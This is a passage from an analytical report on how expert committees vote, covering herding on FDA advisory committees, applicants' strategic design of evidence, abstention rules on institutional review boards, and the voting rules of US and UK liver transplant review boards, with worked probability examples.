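When nobody ever learns which option was right, observers have to judge members in other ways, such as whether they agreed with the recognised expert. A member who cares about reputation then has a reason to follow the cardiologist. This makes forced voting less harmful if the cardiologist is much better informed, since the cardiologist in effect decides. It lowers accuracy when the others have good evidence of their own. In the earlier example, with an expert at 0.83 and two non-experts at 0.79, accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.83 if both non-experts copy the expert.

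Visser and Swank, in *On Committees of Experts* (2007), show that members who want to seem well informed have reason to present a united front. Well-informed people would tend to agree, so open disagreement suggests that somebody has misread the evidence.

### Should votes be public?

Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, compares public and secret votes when members care about their careers. When votes are secret, members tend to go along with whatever the voting rule favours so, for instance, they vote against a reform more often if it needs a supermajority. Publishing the votes makes reforms more likely to pass. But with a suitable voting rule, secrecy can lead to better decisions than openness.

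Fehrler and Hughes reach a less balanced conclusion in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018). Members of their committees differ in accuracy, want to appear competent and talk before they vote. Transparency made members share and combine their information less well, both in theory and in the laboratory, although laboratory participants revealed more than the theory predicted.

These results suggest that members who are allowed to abstain would do so more often if nobody outside the committee could see who had abstained. But secrecy wouldn't remove every reason to vote. The Sydney students described earlier handed in their ballots in envelopes, and more than half of those with no information still paid to vote.

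Apart from any effect on the accuracy of a single decision, open voting makes collusion easier to spot than a secret ballot would. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, discuss the fear of collusion between experts and the drug industry as one reason for open voting.

### What changed at the FDA in 2007

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts on some difficult applications for new drugs and medical devices. A meeting usually lasts a day. Members question the company and the agency's own reviewers, discuss the evidence and then vote. The agency doesn't have to follow the committee's advice.

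These committees don't use forced voting. The official tallies have a column for abstentions as well as for yes and no.

Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud one after another, explaining their votes. Since then they have voted at the same time, usually by pressing a button, so they can't see how their colleagues have voted before casting their own votes. The votes are still public, because each member then states and explains his or her vote for the record. According to meeting transcripts, the switch took place on 1 August 2007. The FDA's draft guidance on the change, *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2007), appeared in the Federal Register that November, and the FDA issued the final version in August 2008.

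Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the switch to estimate how often members had followed earlier votes. Their data cover 10,466 yes and no votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions under the old procedure and 29% under the new one.

They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account. This usually made no difference, because the earlier votes agreed with the member's own view or were too evenly split to outweigh it. About 9% of all votes under the old procedure were "herd votes", which would have gone the other way if the member had ignored the earlier votes. That is nearly one in five of the votes cast by members who took earlier votes into account.

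| Type of member | Estimated share who took earlier votes into account |
|---|---|
| Temporary members | 55% |
| Consumer representatives | 45% |
| Regular members | 38% |
| Patient representatives | 32% |

The members who followed earlier votes the most were not the least informed, so this doesn't look like sensible deference. Newham and Midjord estimate that patient representatives had less precise information than regular members but were the least inclined to follow, though the second estimate is quite uncertain. Temporary members, whom the FDA often brings in for their knowledge of a particular subject, followed the most. Familiarity with the committee may have mattered more than knowledge of the drug, since people at their first meeting were especially likely to vote with the majority so far.

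Newham and Midjord conclude that simultaneous voting makes better use of members' information than sequential voting. Wrong herds were rare in their simulations, but they reduced accuracy enough to make sequential voting worse overall. Newham and Midjord measure accuracy by what an observer could infer from the whole pattern of votes, which suits a committee that advises the FDA. A copied vote gives the FDA little new information about the drug.

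When a board decides by majority, copying another member's vote can be useful. If the heart-drug board had only three members and the cardiologist voted first, the lawyer and the chaplain could follow, and the board would be right 90% of the time, compared with 83% if all three voted their signals at once. Voting in turn helps even if the cardiologist goes last, because the chaplain can cancel the lawyer's vote by voting the other way, leaving the decision to the cardiologist. Simultaneous voting removes both ways of deferring, so it is riskier for a board that also forbids abstention.

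### Herding or poorer discussion?

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 1,091 questions from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, and finds that unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. It offers another explanation for the fall, arguing that members who could no longer learn from one another's votes had more reason to ask questions beforehand.

The transcripts fit this account. After the switch, members directed more of their questions to one another and shared speaking time more equally. Discussions also covered a wider range of topics, measured by how much the words in a transcript vary in meaning. When the study controls for this range, the direct effect of the voting procedure on unanimity falls by more than half and is no longer statistically significant.

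The two explanations are hard to separate. Newham and Midjord's model doesn't include discussion, so what looks like herding in it could be the effect of a narrow discussion. But disagreement may also cause a wide-ranging discussion, in which case the discussion wouldn't explain why fewer votes were unanimous.

The study also finds that drugs recommended under simultaneous voting were less likely to later leave the market over safety or efficacy, or to receive the FDA's most serious warning. This is some of the best evidence that a voting procedure affects the quality of real decisions. But every committee switched at once, so the study compares one period with another, and Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007) reported that the FDA was reforming its conflict-of-interest policy in the same year. The comparison also can't show how many good drugs the committees wrongly turned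 down.

### Information or values?

*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) studies FDA committees from 2007 to 2020, after the switch. It estimates that seven of fifteen committees had more than an 80% chance of eventually making the right recommendation, while four had less than a 50% chance. The weak committees did very well at one task, either approving good products or rejecting bad ones, and poorly at the other. Almost all of their shortfall came from how members weighed the two kinds of mistake, and very little from poor information.

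That might suggest that letting non-experts abstain would do little for these committees. But the model can't detect experts who withhold information, because it assumes that members have no private information and learn only from public answers to their questions. Its clearest result is that cutting discussion, by halving the time for questions or removing it, generally made recommendations much less accurate.

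Canen and Iaryczower find only small differences in values between members considering the same product. Newham and Midjord find a larger gap between two kinds of representative. They estimate that consumer representatives want to be 67% sure before voting yes, while patient representatives want to be 49% sure. If both believed that a drug was 60% likely to deserve a yes, the patient representative would vote yes and the consumer representative would vote no, purely because their thresholds differ.

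### The committees in 2026

The FDA has used these committees less in the past two years. It held seven meetings in 2025, compared with an average of twelve a year from 2021 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, which cites the investment bank Jefferies. In September 2025 the head of the agency's drug centre said he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs, though he later seemed to back away from the idea.

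The agency went against its advisers in three of the seven cases (43%) in 2025, up from 16% between 2020 and 2024. If the old rate still held, three or more disagreements in seven cases would occur about 9% of the time, so the increase may be due to chance.

On 30 April 2026 a cancer committee held the first drug-related meeting in nine months. It voted 6 to 3 against one drug in the morning and 7 to 1 for another in the afternoon, McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. The second vote had one fewer voter, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell whether somebody abstained, withdrew or sat only for the first question. In July another panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they are safe or effective, according to Fidler (2026) in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain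 peptides*.

Some FDA advisory committee members seem to lack preparation or expertise. Sutter (2026), in *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled*, reports an official's complaint that too many members don't prepare. An agency insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had kept the cancer committee from recruiting temporary members who knew the diseases discussed at a May 2025 meeting. On 30 September 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new members, including more scientists and more consumer voices. If the search succeeds, members' knowledge and values will probably vary more.

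### When the right to abstain goes unused

Forced voting does the least harm when board members want the same thing and can talk frankly. The lawyer may start the meeting unable to judge the heart-rhythm data and end it voting for a conclusion that reflects the cardiologist's knowledge. When discussion is less thorough, an obvious expert also limits the harm, provided the others follow the right person and have little useful evidence of their own.

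When values differ, members may have good reason to vote even if they are allowed to abstain. If the lawyer thinks the cardiologist accepts too much risk, she will want to vote whether or not the rules require it. Forced voting then changes little, although she may still be voting with a poor understanding of the drug.

Concern for reputation is a worse reason, because it keeps members voting when they would prefer to leave the decision to someone else. A board that allows abstention in a public roll call may find that nobody abstains. The FDA's voting records could help show how common this is, but Newham and Midjord's estimates can't, because they use only yes and no votes.

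## What if every member relies on evidence supplied by the applicant?

Everyone on the heart-drug board, including the cardiologist, depends on the company's file for information about the drug, so a misleading file can mislead the whole board. The company may also have designed its study with the board's votes in mind.

### Many readers, one report

A board whose members all follow the same report is, as in the earlier example, only as accurate as that report.

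*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) allows for members who read the same report differently. It imagines an ideal reader who draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence. The model assumes that each juror agrees with this reader more often than not, and that jurors misread the evidence independently. But even the ideal reader can be wrong, for example when the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene.

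Let *r* be the probability that the report points the right way, and *M* the probability that a majority reads it as the ideal reader would. In the simplest version of the model, the board's accuracy is

*rM* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *M*).

The second term covers boards that misread a misleading report and so happen to be right. As the board grows, *M* approaches 1 and accuracy approaches *r*.

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and each member reads the report correctly 90% of the time. Each member is then right 74% of the time. The table compares a board of these members with a board whose members are equally accurate but have independent evidence.

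| Members | Accuracy with one shared report | Accuracy with independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 3 | 0.783 | 0.832 |
| 5 | 0.795 | 0.886 |
| 9 | 0.799 | 0.943 |
| very many | 0.800 | 1 |

Extra readers correct one another's misreadings of the report, and five readers already provide most of that benefit. But they can't correct errors in the report itself, and neither can discussion if the members have only the report to discuss.

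Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, showed that Condorcet's conclusion about large groups still holds if votes are only weakly correlated on average, which free speech may help to ensure. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a more general result that requires the average covariance between voters (how far their votes move together) to become small as the group grows. A shared report breaks this condition. In the example above, the correlation between any two members' votes stays at 0.53 however many members join.

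Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) conclude, more modestly, that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. Even that may be too optimistic for a board, since Kaniovski (2008) finds that when jurors' votes are positively correlated, adding jurors can make the jury less accurate until it reaches a certain size.

### When a yes vote is unpopular

Shared evidence also affects whether members are willing to vote yes. In *Similarity of Information and Collective Action*, Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2024) consider a monetary policy committee that may raise interest rates. The public opposes any rise and can see who voted for one, so members who vote yes face public disapproval. A member who thinks a rise is needed will vote for it only if that vote is likely enough to change the result.

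Suppose there are three members, a rise is needed, and one member has seen evidence of this. If each of the other two has an independent 70% chance of seeing it too, there is a 49% chance that both see it, a 42% chance that exactly one does, and a 9% chance that neither does. If all three rely on the same source, the other two are certain to see it.

When a rise needs all three votes, sharing a source increases the chance that this member's vote matters from 49% to 100%, if the others vote according to what they see. When it needs only two, the chance falls from 42% to zero, because the other two can pass the proposal on their own. Each member then has a reason to leave the unpopular vote to the others. Basak and colleagues find more generally that more similar information strengthens the incentive to vote yes when many votes are needed and can weaken it when few are.

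A board that approves controversial drugs in public could have the same problem. Forced voting wouldn't solve it, because a member who wants to avoid blame can vote no.

### An applicant who chooses the test

So far the report has been misleading only by accident. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a party can influence a rational decision maker by choosing what evidence to collect, without lying or hiding anything. Its example is a prosecutor who decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to run, but the same numbers apply to a drug company.

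Suppose 30 in every 100 drugs are sound, and the board approves a drug if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. Neither the company nor the board knows whether this drug is sound. The company chooses a test, everyone knows how the test works, and the company must report the result honestly.

Without a test, the board refuses every drug. With a perfect test, it approves the 30 in 100 that are sound. The company can get more drugs approved with a test that passes all 30 sound drugs and 30 of the 70 unsound ones. A drug that passes is then exactly 50% likely to be sound, so the board approves all 60.

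The board knows all this and still has no reason to refuse a drug that passes the test. But the test doesn't make the board's decisions more accurate. With the test, the board is right about 70 drugs in 100, because it approves 30 sound ones and refuses 40 unsound ones. It would also be right about 70 if it refused every drug.

No test would win the company more approvals. The company never wants a sound drug to fail, because letting it pass adds an approval and makes a pass more convincing. It lets unsound drugs pass until the board is only just willing to approve. In general, if a share *s* of drugs is sound and the board requires a probability of at least *t* that a drug is sound, where *t* is larger than *s*, the company can get at most *s*/*t* of its drugs approved. At that maximum, a share 1 − *t* of the approved drugs is unsound.

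### One demanding member

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the model to groups that vote. Suppose four of the five members of the heart-drug board will approve if they are 50% sure the drug is sound, but the fifth needs to be 80% sure. The company can ignore the fifth member if the board decides by simple majority, but if approval must be unanimous, it needs a stricter test that only 3 in 28 unsound drugs pass.

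| Per 100 drugs | Simple majority | Unanimity | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 37.5 | 30 |
| Approved but unsound | 30 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Right decisions | 70 | 92.5 | 100 |

Under unanimity, one in five approved drugs is unsound instead of one in two. The other four members also benefit, although they would have accepted weaker evidence. Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that every member does at least as well under unanimity as under any less demanding rule, provided that the members would all agree once they knew the truth and that they rank the possible cases in the same order from worst to best.

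This seems to contradict Feddersen and Pesendorfer's finding that unanimity can convict more innocent people. Their jurors each have private evidence, and unanimity gives them a reason to vote against it. Alonso and Câmara's voters all see the same public evidence, so they learn nothing from imagining that their vote is pivotal. Instead, the voting rule affects them by changing the quality of the evidence they see.

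Unanimity has a drawback when members disagree about more than the facts. If the fifth member would refuse every trial, the board approves nothing and the company has no reason to run a useful test. Members who rank the cases in the same order but have different standards for approval face a trade-off between better evidence and too many refusals. Even so, Alonso and Câmara find that most of them do at least as well under any supermajority rule as under a simple majority, if a majority would refuse the proposal when it had no evidence.

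The board might prefer to announce that it will refuse any drug without a perfect test, but a voting rule is easier to stick to than that threat. If the company brings a good but imperfect test, and the result makes the drug 60% likely to be sound, four of the five members would rather approve the drug than refuse it.

### A different majority each time

When a proposal doesn't need everyone's vote, the applicant can also exploit disagreements between members. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, three voters decide on a policy that would help one of them and hurt the other two. Suppose they represent three regions, and the policy is worth +1.1 to the region it helps and −1 to each of the others. Each region is equally likely to gain.

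With no evidence, each voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. If a study named the region that gains, the other two would vote no. But the applicant can commission a study that names only one of the two losing regions. Each of the other two voters then has an even chance of gaining and expects to gain 0.05, so both vote yes. The policy passes whichever losing region the study names, and all three voters are worse off on average than without the study.

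Something similar can happen to members who would agree if they knew the truth. Suppose they would all refuse a drug that damages either the heart or the liver, but they differ in how much each danger worries them. The company could design a study with two kinds of favourable result, one leaving some doubt about the heart and the other about the liver, so that a different majority would approve the drug in each case.

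Alonso and Câmara show that when approval must be unanimous, the test that is best for the applicant never leaves any voter worse off than having no test, because the same result has to convince everyone. If approval needs only *k* votes out of a larger group, at most *k* − 1 voters can gain from the test. On a five-member board that decides by simple majority, at most two members can gain.

### Evidence the applicant can hide

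Often the applicant already has the evidence and only decides whether to show it. Jackson and Tan (2013), in *Deliberation, disclosure of information, and voting*, study voters who consult outside experts before they vote. The experts may have a stake in the result, and they can conceal what they know but can't lie about it. They can reveal more under unanimity than under simple majority, and unanimity can also leave people better off overall. However, the rule that brings out the most information isn't always the best one.

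Suppose 60 in 100 drugs are sound, and for one drug in five the company has a study that settles whether it is. The board doesn't know which companies have one. A company with a bad result keeps quiet, so the board can't tell a bad result from no study. If all 12 companies with a good result show it, 88 stay silent, and 48 of their drugs, about 55%, are sound.

Members who need to be only 50% sure will therefore approve every drug, whether or not the company shows them any evidence, and they will be right on 60 of every 100. If approval also needs the vote of a member who wants to be 80% sure, companies have to show their good results. The board then approves 12 drugs, all of them sound, but it refuses 48 other sound ones and is right on only 52 of every 100. The stricter rule makes companies disclose more evidence but produces worse decisions, unless it also leads them to run more studies.

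The board can infer much more from a company's silence when it knows that the company has a study. If every company had one, the board could treat silence as a bad result and get every decision right.

An applicant can also use an endorser to persuade the voters. In an extension of Alonso and Câmara's model, the applicant privately shows the facts to an endorser whose preferences everyone knows, and the endorser then advises the voters. If the applicant can choose any endorser, it can do as well as it could with the best test. The ideal endorser is less eager for approval than the applicant but more eager than the voters.

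### What a right to abstain can still do

If all five members read the same report equally well, letting them abstain adds no information to the decision. In the earlier case, the lawyer had reason to abstain because her vote might cancel the vote of a colleague with better evidence. Here no colleague has better evidence, and if she abstains, the others decide from the same report she read.

If members differ in how well they read the applicant's report, abstention can still help, but it helps less when the report is less reliable. Suppose the earlier accuracies of 90% for the cardiologist and 65% for each of the two non-experts now describe how well they read the report. A majority of all three then reads it correctly 83% of the time, compared with 90% for the cardiologist alone. If the report itself is right 80% of the time, the board is right 70% of the time when all three vote and 74%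 when the cardiologist decides alone, a difference of four points. If the report is right only 60% of the time, the difference is little more than one point.

Abstention can also change whom the applicant has to convince. Suppose three of the five members have no opinion and will vote yes by default if they have to vote. The company already has a majority, so it needs no test. If those three abstain under a votes-cast rule, the company has to convince the other two. If both approve at 50%, it will choose the test that passes 60 drugs in 100. That test is still poor, but it raises the share of right decisions from 30% to 70%.

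The effect can also go the other way. Suppose the drug is approved as long as nobody votes against it, and the member who wants to be 80% sure abstains when in doubt. The company can then go back to the easier test. If members had to vote, that member would vote no when in doubt, so the company would have to use the stricter test.

### How much control do real applicants have?

Few applicants control the evidence as fully as the model assumes, or are as bound by what they find. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the applicant openly commits to a test before seeing any results and can't distort them afterwards. They think drug trials come reasonably close, since companies must submit the design to the FDA in advance, and leading medical journals consider only randomised trials that were registered before the first patient enrolled. Many other applicants can try several tests and then choose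 which one to mention. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an applicant who can't commit never gains more from persuasion than one who can, so 60 approvals in 100 is the most any applicant could get in their example. A less trustworthy applicant may persuade the board less often, because the board has less reason to believe a good result.

The company also has to know how demanding the board is and how common sound drugs are. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who, unlike the judge, doesn't know how common guilt is. If the drug company thinks that 40% of drugs are sound when only 30% are, it will choose a test that two thirds of unsound drugs pass. A drug that passes is then only 39% likely to be sound, so the board will reject every drug. A company that is unsure would do well to choose a stricter test.

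The board may also be able to order its own study. A drug that passes the company's test is exactly on the borderline, so even a little extra evidence is useful. Suppose the board's study is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of those in the company's test. If the company hasn't planned for the board's study, the board will judge 88 drugs in 100 correctly instead of 70.

A company that expects the second study does best to switch to a test that makes some drugs look so good that the board would approve them even after a bad second result. The board is then right about 80 drugs in 100, the same as if it had relied on its own study alone. If only the cardiologist sees the results of the second study, one member again knows more than the others, and the lawyer has a reason to abstain.

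## How do medical ethics committees and organ allocation boards treat a member who cannot decide?

The lawyer on the heart-drug board may have good reason to abstain, but the effect depends on her board's rules. An abstention on an American ethics committee counts against the study. A doctor on the American board that reviews requests for liver transplant priority has been able to ask for someone else to take a case the doctor can't judge.

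### Institutional review boards

In the United States, research on people needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB) if the federal health department funds it or the FDA regulates it. An IRB can stop a study, whereas the FDA's advisory committees only make recommendations.

Two federal regulations, 45 CFR 46.108(b) and 21 CFR 56.108(c), set the voting rule for institutional review boards. *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017), issued jointly by the FDA and the health department, states that a study needs "the approval of a majority of those members present at the meeting". An abstention therefore has the same effect as a no vote, although the minutes must list the two separately.

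The effect can be large. Suppose all nine members of a board are present. Five can each judge the file correctly with probability 0.8, and the other four can only guess.

| What the four undecided members do | Sound studies refused | Unsound studies approved |
|---|---|---|
| leave the room | 6% | 6% |
| toss a coin each | 13% | 13% |
| stay and abstain | 67% | 0.03% |

If the four stay and abstain, approval still takes five votes, so all five informed members have to vote for it. When sound and unsound studies are equally common, the board is then right 66% of the time, compared with 87% if the four vote at random. The usual advice that a member who knows nothing should abstain is therefore wrong in this example, unless approving an unsound study is at least about four times as bad as refusing a sound one. Some members of an ethics committee may well think it is, especially since the researcher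 can respond to a refusal.

An undecided member often has better options than abstaining or guessing. The board can require changes before it approves a study, and its written procedures may let it postpone a decision until it has more information. It can also invite a consultant with expertise it lacks. The consultant cannot vote, even if they understand a study's heart-rhythm data, for example, better than any member does. This matters little if the consultant can explain the data well enough for the members to act on it.

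### Recusal, quorum and lay members

The FDA guidance treats a member with a conflict of interest differently from one who can't decide. A recused member doesn't count towards the quorum, and the minutes may not record the recusal as an abstention. For example, suppose eight members of a ten-member board are present. Approval needs five votes, even if one member abstains. If that member is recused instead, seven members count as present and four votes are enough.

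Too many recusals can prevent a vote. A ten-member board needs six members for a quorum, so if eight attend and three are recused, the remaining five can't vote on the study. The board may bring in alternates to replace the recused members.

The quorum must also include at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific. If the only such member leaves, the board can't vote, even if every scientist is still there. This member must be present but doesn't have to vote yes or no, so one who stays and abstains preserves the quorum but makes approval harder.

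A lay member may, however, be the expert on part of a study. An IRB may approve a study only if it meets every criterion, including proper informed consent, and the lawyer on the heart-drug board may understand the consent form better than the cardiologist does. If she finds a serious flaw in it, she can confidently vote no without understanding the heart-rhythm data, but if she finds none, she still doesn't know whether the drug is safe. The board would therefore learn more from her no than from her yes, but she has to cast a single vote on the whole study, including the parts she doesn't understand.

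Many IRBs also assign one or two primary reviewers, who study the whole file and present it to the other members. This saves the others much of the reading, but if they just trust the presentation, it has the same effect as a single shared report.

### Six abstentions and a sheep trial

*Majority Rules?*, a teaching case published by the National Institutes of Health's Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare, deals with abstention on a committee that reviews animal research. The committee, at an imaginary university, considers a trial of a drug against intestinal parasites in sheep. Fifteen of its 20 members attend. Six vote for the study, three vote against it and six abstain.

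The chair declares the study approved by six votes to three. A member named Stanza objects that approval needs eight votes, a majority of the 15 present. When the chair replies that abstentions don't count, Stanza answers that in that case only nine people have voted, fewer than the 11 needed for a quorum.

Two veterinarians who commented on the case disagreed about what to do. Ronald McLaughlin would have declared the study approved, relying on Robert's Rules for the meaning of a majority. Hugh Harroff would have postponed the decision and talked to the members individually. He thought that involvement in the study was the only valid reason to abstain, and that everyone else should have to vote.

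Officials from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Agriculture sided partly with Stanza. The federal rules for animal research require approval by a majority of the quorum present, and they override ordinary meeting procedure. All 15 members were present, including those who abstained, so the study needed eight votes. But the officials added that the committee had only withheld approval of the study, not disapproved it.

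The six undecided members could have changed the result by leaving, but only if the right number of them left.

| Undecided members who leave | Members present | Yes votes needed | Result with six yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 8 | approval withheld |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | approval withheld |
| 4 | 11 | 6 | approved |
| 5 | 10 | no quorum | no vote |

Harroff's proposal would probably have led to approval as well. He expected a good study to win once everyone voted, but that depends on what the six members know. The study would have needed only two of their votes, so it would have passed 89% of the time even if the six had voted by tossing coins.

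The result could also be different if the six members had abstained because of conflicts of interest. McLaughlin would then not count them as members. The committee would have 14 members and a quorum of eight, and six votes out of nine would be enough. But if they still count, the committee has 20 members, and the nine who remain are not a quorum and can't vote. The officials did not address this version of the case.

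### The National Liver Review Board

The United States ranks most adults waiting for a liver by a score that estimates how urgently they need one. The score understates the urgency for some patients, including many with liver cancer, so their hospital can request a higher score. An approved request moves the patient ahead of others on the list.

Until 2019, 11 regional boards reviewed these requests. Patients with the same diagnosis could get different scores or decisions depending on where they lived. On 14 May 2019, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules, replaced the regional boards with a single National Liver Review Board. *An Early Look at the National Liver Review Board* (Noreen, Hirose and colleagues, 2020) gives consistency as one of the main reasons for the change.

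Transplant hospitals appoint the reviewers and are encouraged to choose surgeons and liver specialists with current transplant experience. The board has separate sections for adult liver cancer, other adult conditions and children. This removes some of the inequality in members' knowledge, because a specialist in adult cancer doesn't normally have to judge a child with a metabolic disease. OPTN's *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS* proposed that adult requests not covered by national policy go to the section with the right expertise.

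OPTN's *National Liver Review Board Operational Guidelines* (2020) give the voting rules. Each request goes to five randomly chosen reviewers from the relevant section. A reviewer can vote to approve the request, vote to deny it or ask for it to be reassigned. The board denies any request that gets fewer than four approvals.

A reviewer who asks for reassignment doesn't have to guess, and doesn't leave the board one vote short as an abstaining IRB member would. The guidelines don't list acceptable reasons for asking, though, so a reviewer could use reassignment to avoid issuing an unpleasant refusal.

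### Reviewers who don't vote

Under the 2020 guidelines, reviewers have seven days to vote and get reminders after the third and fifth days. On the eighth day, the case goes to another randomly chosen reviewer. The chair may remove anyone who misses more than 5% of their cases in six months, and a removed reviewer can't serve again for three years.

An earlier rule called for removing reviewers who missed three votes in a year. According to OPTN (2020), a quarter of all reviewers were replaced on at least three cases in the board's first four months. Enforcing the rule would have removed many of the board's members, and OPTN proposed the percentage threshold instead.

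Penalties for not voting may lead some reviewers to vote without reading the file. A busy reviewer on the seventh day can avoid the penalty this way, and an uninformed vote is harder to detect than a missing one. If reassignment carries no penalty, that reviewer has an honest alternative.

The rules on silence have changed since then. By June 2025 the review period was 21 days, according to OPTN's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Subcommittee* (2025), and staff reported that reviewers dealt with most cases in the first week. If reviewers don't respond within the 21 days, the request is approved by default, according to UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026). One subcommittee member worried about shortening the period, because the board exists to vote on requests, not to approve them automatically. The chair thought it wrong to penalise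 a patient for the board's failure to do its job.

Silence can therefore favour the applicant on the liver board, but it counts against the applicant on an IRB. The difference makes some sense, because a researcher whose study isn't approved can usually wait for another meeting, while a patient who needs a liver may not be able to.

### Four votes out of five

Suppose that each reviewer independently has an accuracy of 0.8, and call a request sound if the patient deserves the score that the hospital is asking for. The chance that at least four of the five reviewers approve a sound request is

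5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.737.

So the board refuses about 26% of sound requests. It approves an unsound one only if at least four reviewers make a mistake, which happens 0.7% of the time.

At the June 2025 meeting, the rule still required four of five votes, but members discussed whether three should be enough. The table compares the two rules and shows what happens if two of the five reviewers vote without being able to judge the case.

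| | Four of five: sound refused | Four of five: unsound approved | Three of five: sound refused | Three of five: unsound approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five can judge the case | 26% | 0.7% | 6% | 6% |
| Two toss coins | 52% | 3% | 18% | 18% |
| Two always approve | 10% | 10% | 0.8% | 49% |
| Two always deny | 100% | 0% | 49% | 0.8% |

Under the four-of-five rule, two random votes raise the share of sound requests that the board refuses from 26% to 52%. They also make the board more than four times as likely to approve an unsound request. If both reviewers ask for reassignment and informed colleagues replace them, the figures return to those in the top row.

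Ordinary abstention would be much worse. If one reviewer abstained and the request still needed four approvals, all four of the others would have to approve it, and the board would refuse 59% of sound requests. If two abstained, the board could not approve any request.

Reviewers who can't judge a case might also approve it to give the patient the benefit of the doubt. If two reviewers do this under the four-of-five rule, the request needs only two of the other three votes, a simple majority of the informed reviewers. Under the three-of-five rule, the same habit would let through about half of all unsound requests. Relaxing the rule would therefore do more harm if uninformed reviewers tend to say yes than if they guess or ask for reassignment.

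Reassignment works only if reviewers recognise when they can't judge a case, and if there are enough others who can. Suppose 60% of the reviewers in a section understand a rare disease, and the rest always pass such cases on. Finding five informed reviewers then takes more than eight assignments on average. Each assignment can take up to a week under the 2020 guidelines, although replacements for several reviewers can work at the same time. A national board has a much larger pool of reviewers than a hospital's ethics committee, which may have only one cardiologist, who may be away.

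### What the hospital knows

Even if the five reviewers are excellent liver specialists, they may know less about the patient than the hospital's doctors, who have examined the patient and can repeat a scan or ask about symptoms. The reviewers rely on the information in the hospital's request, along with national policy and guidance on particular diseases.

In *The Pediatric National Liver Review Board*, Foutz, Martinez and colleagues (2021) studied 799 requests made on behalf of children in the board's first ten and a half months. The board denied 207 of them, or 26%. (This matches the 26% in the calculation above only by coincidence, since the denied requests may include unsound ones.) In 97% of the denials, the reviewers thought that the hospital had asked for too many points, given too little information, or both.

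The hospital has to supply the missing information, because another liver specialist would be given the same form. A hospital whose request is denied can read the reviewers' comments and appeal. The same five reviewers then vote again, and four must again approve.

If five new reviewers voted independently each time, only about 7% of sound requests would fail twice. A second vote by the same five people helps less unless the hospital adds something or a reviewer reconsiders. But those reviewers know what they found missing and can check whether the hospital has provided it.

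If the second vote fails, the hospital can take the case to an appeals team, which meets by conference call. One of the hospital's doctors can join the call to speak for the patient, which gives reviewers their first chance to ask questions. Approval requires a majority plus one. Under the 2020 guidelines, if fewer than five team members attend on two occasions, the request is approved automatically. The final appeal is to OPTN's liver committee. Only the hospital can appeal, not the patient.

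Half of the 128 children whose requests the board had denied for these reasons appealed, and 69% of those appeals succeeded. Another 38 children had a new request instead, and 84% of those succeeded. The hospitals most often asked for fewer points the second time, so many of these successes were not simple reversals. In 12 cases the hospital added nothing to its written account, and in ten of those it lowered its request.

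The calculation with sound and unsound requests leaves out this kind of bargaining. A reviewer may be sure that a child needs more priority but think the hospital has asked for too much. Such a reviewer can vote no to get a lower request without being undecided or opposed to every increase.

The reviewers may also have partly different interests. They work at transplant hospitals, and many have patients on the list. A higher score for one patient can mean a longer wait for another. This weakens the case for deferring to a better-informed colleague.

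### Britain's appeals panel

The United Kingdom has a similar board, the National Appeals Panel, for patients who don't meet the national criteria for a liver transplant. Each of the country's seven liver transplant centres has one vote, except the centre that proposes the patient. Under NHSBT's *Liver Transplantation* (2026), the policy of the British transplant service, an appeal succeeds if at least four of the other six centres are in favour.

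If each centre judged appeals correctly 80% of the time, the centres would refuse 10% of sound appeals and approve 1.7% of unsound ones under this rule. If two of them voted at random, those figures would rise to 24% and 6%. If two didn't vote and an appeal still needed four votes, the centres would refuse 59% of sound appeals and approve 0.2% of unsound ones.

The effect of a centre's silence depends on how urgent the case is. In the most urgent cases, centres are expected to answer within 12 hours and the appeal needs four positive responses, so not replying has the same effect as objecting. In other cases, the chair, who otherwise has no vote, decides if the panel hasn't reached a decision after seven working days. This allows a decision when too many centres are undecided, but leaves it to one person.

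For children, the policy instead limits review to the two other centres that treat children, so centres that transplant only adults don't have to guess. This is like reassignment, except that it happens before any reviewer has to admit they don't know enough to judge the case.

Between 2011 and 2020 the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128, or 86%. Among the 95 adults who received a transplant after a successful appeal, 90% were alive five years later. That suggests the panel was good at identifying patients who would do well, but it doesn't show whether the 19 adults it turned down would have done badly, since none of them received a transplant through the panel.

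### Ties and delays on regional heart boards

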